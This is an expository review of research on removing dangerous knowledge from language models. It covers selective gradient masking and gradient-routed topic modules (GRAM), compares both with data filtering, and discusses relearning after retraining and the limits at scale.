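A developer could build in a location for dangerous knowledge from the start, so that it is easy to delete later. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried this with a method they call selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used biology, 3.7% of the text, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The method has five steps:

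1. In every layer, reserve one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology.
2. On text labelled as biology, run the whole model but update only the reserved weights. The other weights help with the prediction but learn nothing from it.
3. On a tenth of the remaining text, set the reserved weights to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
4. On all other text, train the whole model normally.
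5. After training, set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

The last step is a zero ablation, and the third step prepares the rest of the model for it, much as dropout does.

Shilov and colleagues compared the result with data filtering, which leaves unwanted text out of training. A weak filter removed only biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. To make the losses comparable, the researchers calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to predict each kind of text equally well:

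| Text | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | about 95% | about 95% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General topics | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Gradient masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. It reduced general ability somewhat, while filtering improved it somewhat because the filtered models were trained on a larger amount of general text within the same training budget.

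The method also made the model worse at biology even before anything was deleted. With the reserved weights still in place, it predicted biology only as well as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. A version with more reserved neurons and looser masking did as well as an ordinary model trained with 70% of the computation before deletion, and 12% after. A developer who wants to offer the full model to trusted users therefore has to accept less complete removal for everyone else.

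### Wrong labels and relearning

If a filter misses dangerous text, the model learns from that text as usual. Shilov and colleagues tested whether gradient masking handles missed text better by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed only as well in Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.

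The proposed explanation is that training on labelled Spanish text first builds up Spanish ability in the reserved weights, and the model then relies on those weights for unlabelled Spanish text, which mostly changes them too. Measurements partly support this, since Spanish text changed the reserved weights far more than English text did. But both languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the size of the updates can't be the whole explanation. Spanish is also an easy case because it shares few words with English. When all the Spanish text was labelled, gradient masking removed Spanish no better than filtering did.

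Shilov and colleagues then retrained the Wikipedia models on a mixture that was half biology, and counted the steps until each matched an unfiltered model on biology. A model trained on biology normally and then put through an unlearning method called RMU took 50 steps. The weakly filtered model took 325, and the strictly filtered and gradient-masked models both took 350.

Part of this resistance could have come from the gradient-masked model being slightly worse in general. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability was similar to the gradient-masked model's. In this comparison, gradient masking did about as well as the weak filter. The gradient-masked model's biology loss fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's, which suggests that deletion removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

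### A removable module for each topic

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. The work took place at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Their method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small group of extra neurons to every MLP block for each topic. If E₁ is the ordinary MLP and E₂, E₃ and so on are the topic modules, the block's output is

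E₁(h) + Σ mᵢEᵢ(h)

where mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if it is off. Text on a topic runs through the general weights and that topic's module, and always updates the module. General text updates the general weights, sometimes with a random module switched on as well.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that the general weights are frozen while the model learns from a topic's text. In the main experiments, they were frozen only part of the time, and 30 to 50% of the batches of topic text updated them too. Roland and colleagues varied this share in a small model trained on children's stories, with story topics such as alien encounters in place of dangerous subjects. They scored each version by how far through its training an ordinary model reached the same loss, so 1 means equal to the finished ordinary model:

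| Version | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Modules, 0% of topic batches update general weights | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Modules, 30% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Modules, 100% | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Scores on removed topics are high throughout because predicting a story about aliens, for example, mostly requires knowing ordinary English. With a share of 30%, deleting modules gave almost the same results as filtering. With a share of 100%, every topic still had its own module, but deleting it removed much less of the model's ability on that topic, and a little retraining restored nearly all of what was lost.

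Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million tokens on each of four topics (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code). Deleting modules again matched filtering, including after an attacker retrained the model on half a million tokens. Each topic had its own module that could be on or off, so one training run gave 16 configurations. The comparison with filtering covered the five configurations with no module or one module on. In another test, with all four on, the model predicted virology text as well as it did with the virology module alone.

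A simpler method also matched filtering. It trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a separate LoRA add-on for each topic. But the add-ons interfered with each other when all of them were on. The method also did worse than GRAM when half the training text had no topic labels. In a 400-million-parameter model trained this way, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed topics (lower is better), while both filtering and the LoRA method scored 0.85. The labels were missing at random, whereas a real classifier might consistently miss the same kind of dangerous text.

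### How far the results reach

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with only one training run at each of the two largest. Deletion gave similar results to filtering at every size, and performance on the removed topics fell further behind that of an ordinary model as size increased. But they note that the larger models were still better at the removed topics than the smaller ones, which matters because misuse depends on a model's absolute ability.

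All these scores measure how well a model predicts text. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. Nobody has tested either method on a frontier-scale model, and Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model. It's also unknown whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

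Deletion doesn't stop a determined attacker either. Roland and colleagues expect that retraining on much more data would partly restore the removed knowledge, even in a filtered model. A user could also put the missing information into the prompt.

Knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses is a harder problem. Much of what a model needs to know to help make a vaccine would also help someone develop a biological weapon. If that knowledge is in the virology module, deleting the module also removes what the model needs for legitimate medicine. If it is in the general weights, it remains after the module is deleted. Better labels can't solve this, because the same fact serves both purposes.

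### Why this says little about ordinary models

The three module versions in the children's stories experiment had the same design and deletion procedure. They differed only in how often the general weights could learn from topic text, and deletion removed less when those weights learned more. Deletion worked well when training had kept most of the topic out of the general weights, so having a dedicated module wasn't enough by itself.

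Ordinary training has no such restriction, since any text can change any weight. It is closest to the 100% version, but without a module that the developers set aside. The success of deletion in GRAM therefore doesn't show that an ordinary model has a virology module. Some abilities may still become concentrated without deliberate confinement, as Orgad and colleagues found for harmful answers, but retraining largely restored those answers. Shone and Dunlap also found that most unlearning methods hid knowledge rather than removing it.

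Clean deletion also requires the rest of the model to work without the deleted part. When Roland and colleagues kept a random module switched on for all general text during training, the general weights came to depend on the modules. Deleting all the modules then lowered the score on general text to 0.79, even though they were meant for particular topics. Ordinary training does not prepare a model to lose a part, so deleting one may do similar damage even if it is the right one.

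Models in which a capability's location is known are still useful for checking substitution tests. A test that can't find the virology module in a GRAM model shouldn't be trusted to find virology in an ordinary model. Passing is weaker evidence, because the module is a single block that the developers designed to be removable. The scattered weights that Boglioni and colleagues used are a harder test. Each person's details still have one assigned set of weights, though, while an ordinary model may store the same fact in several places.
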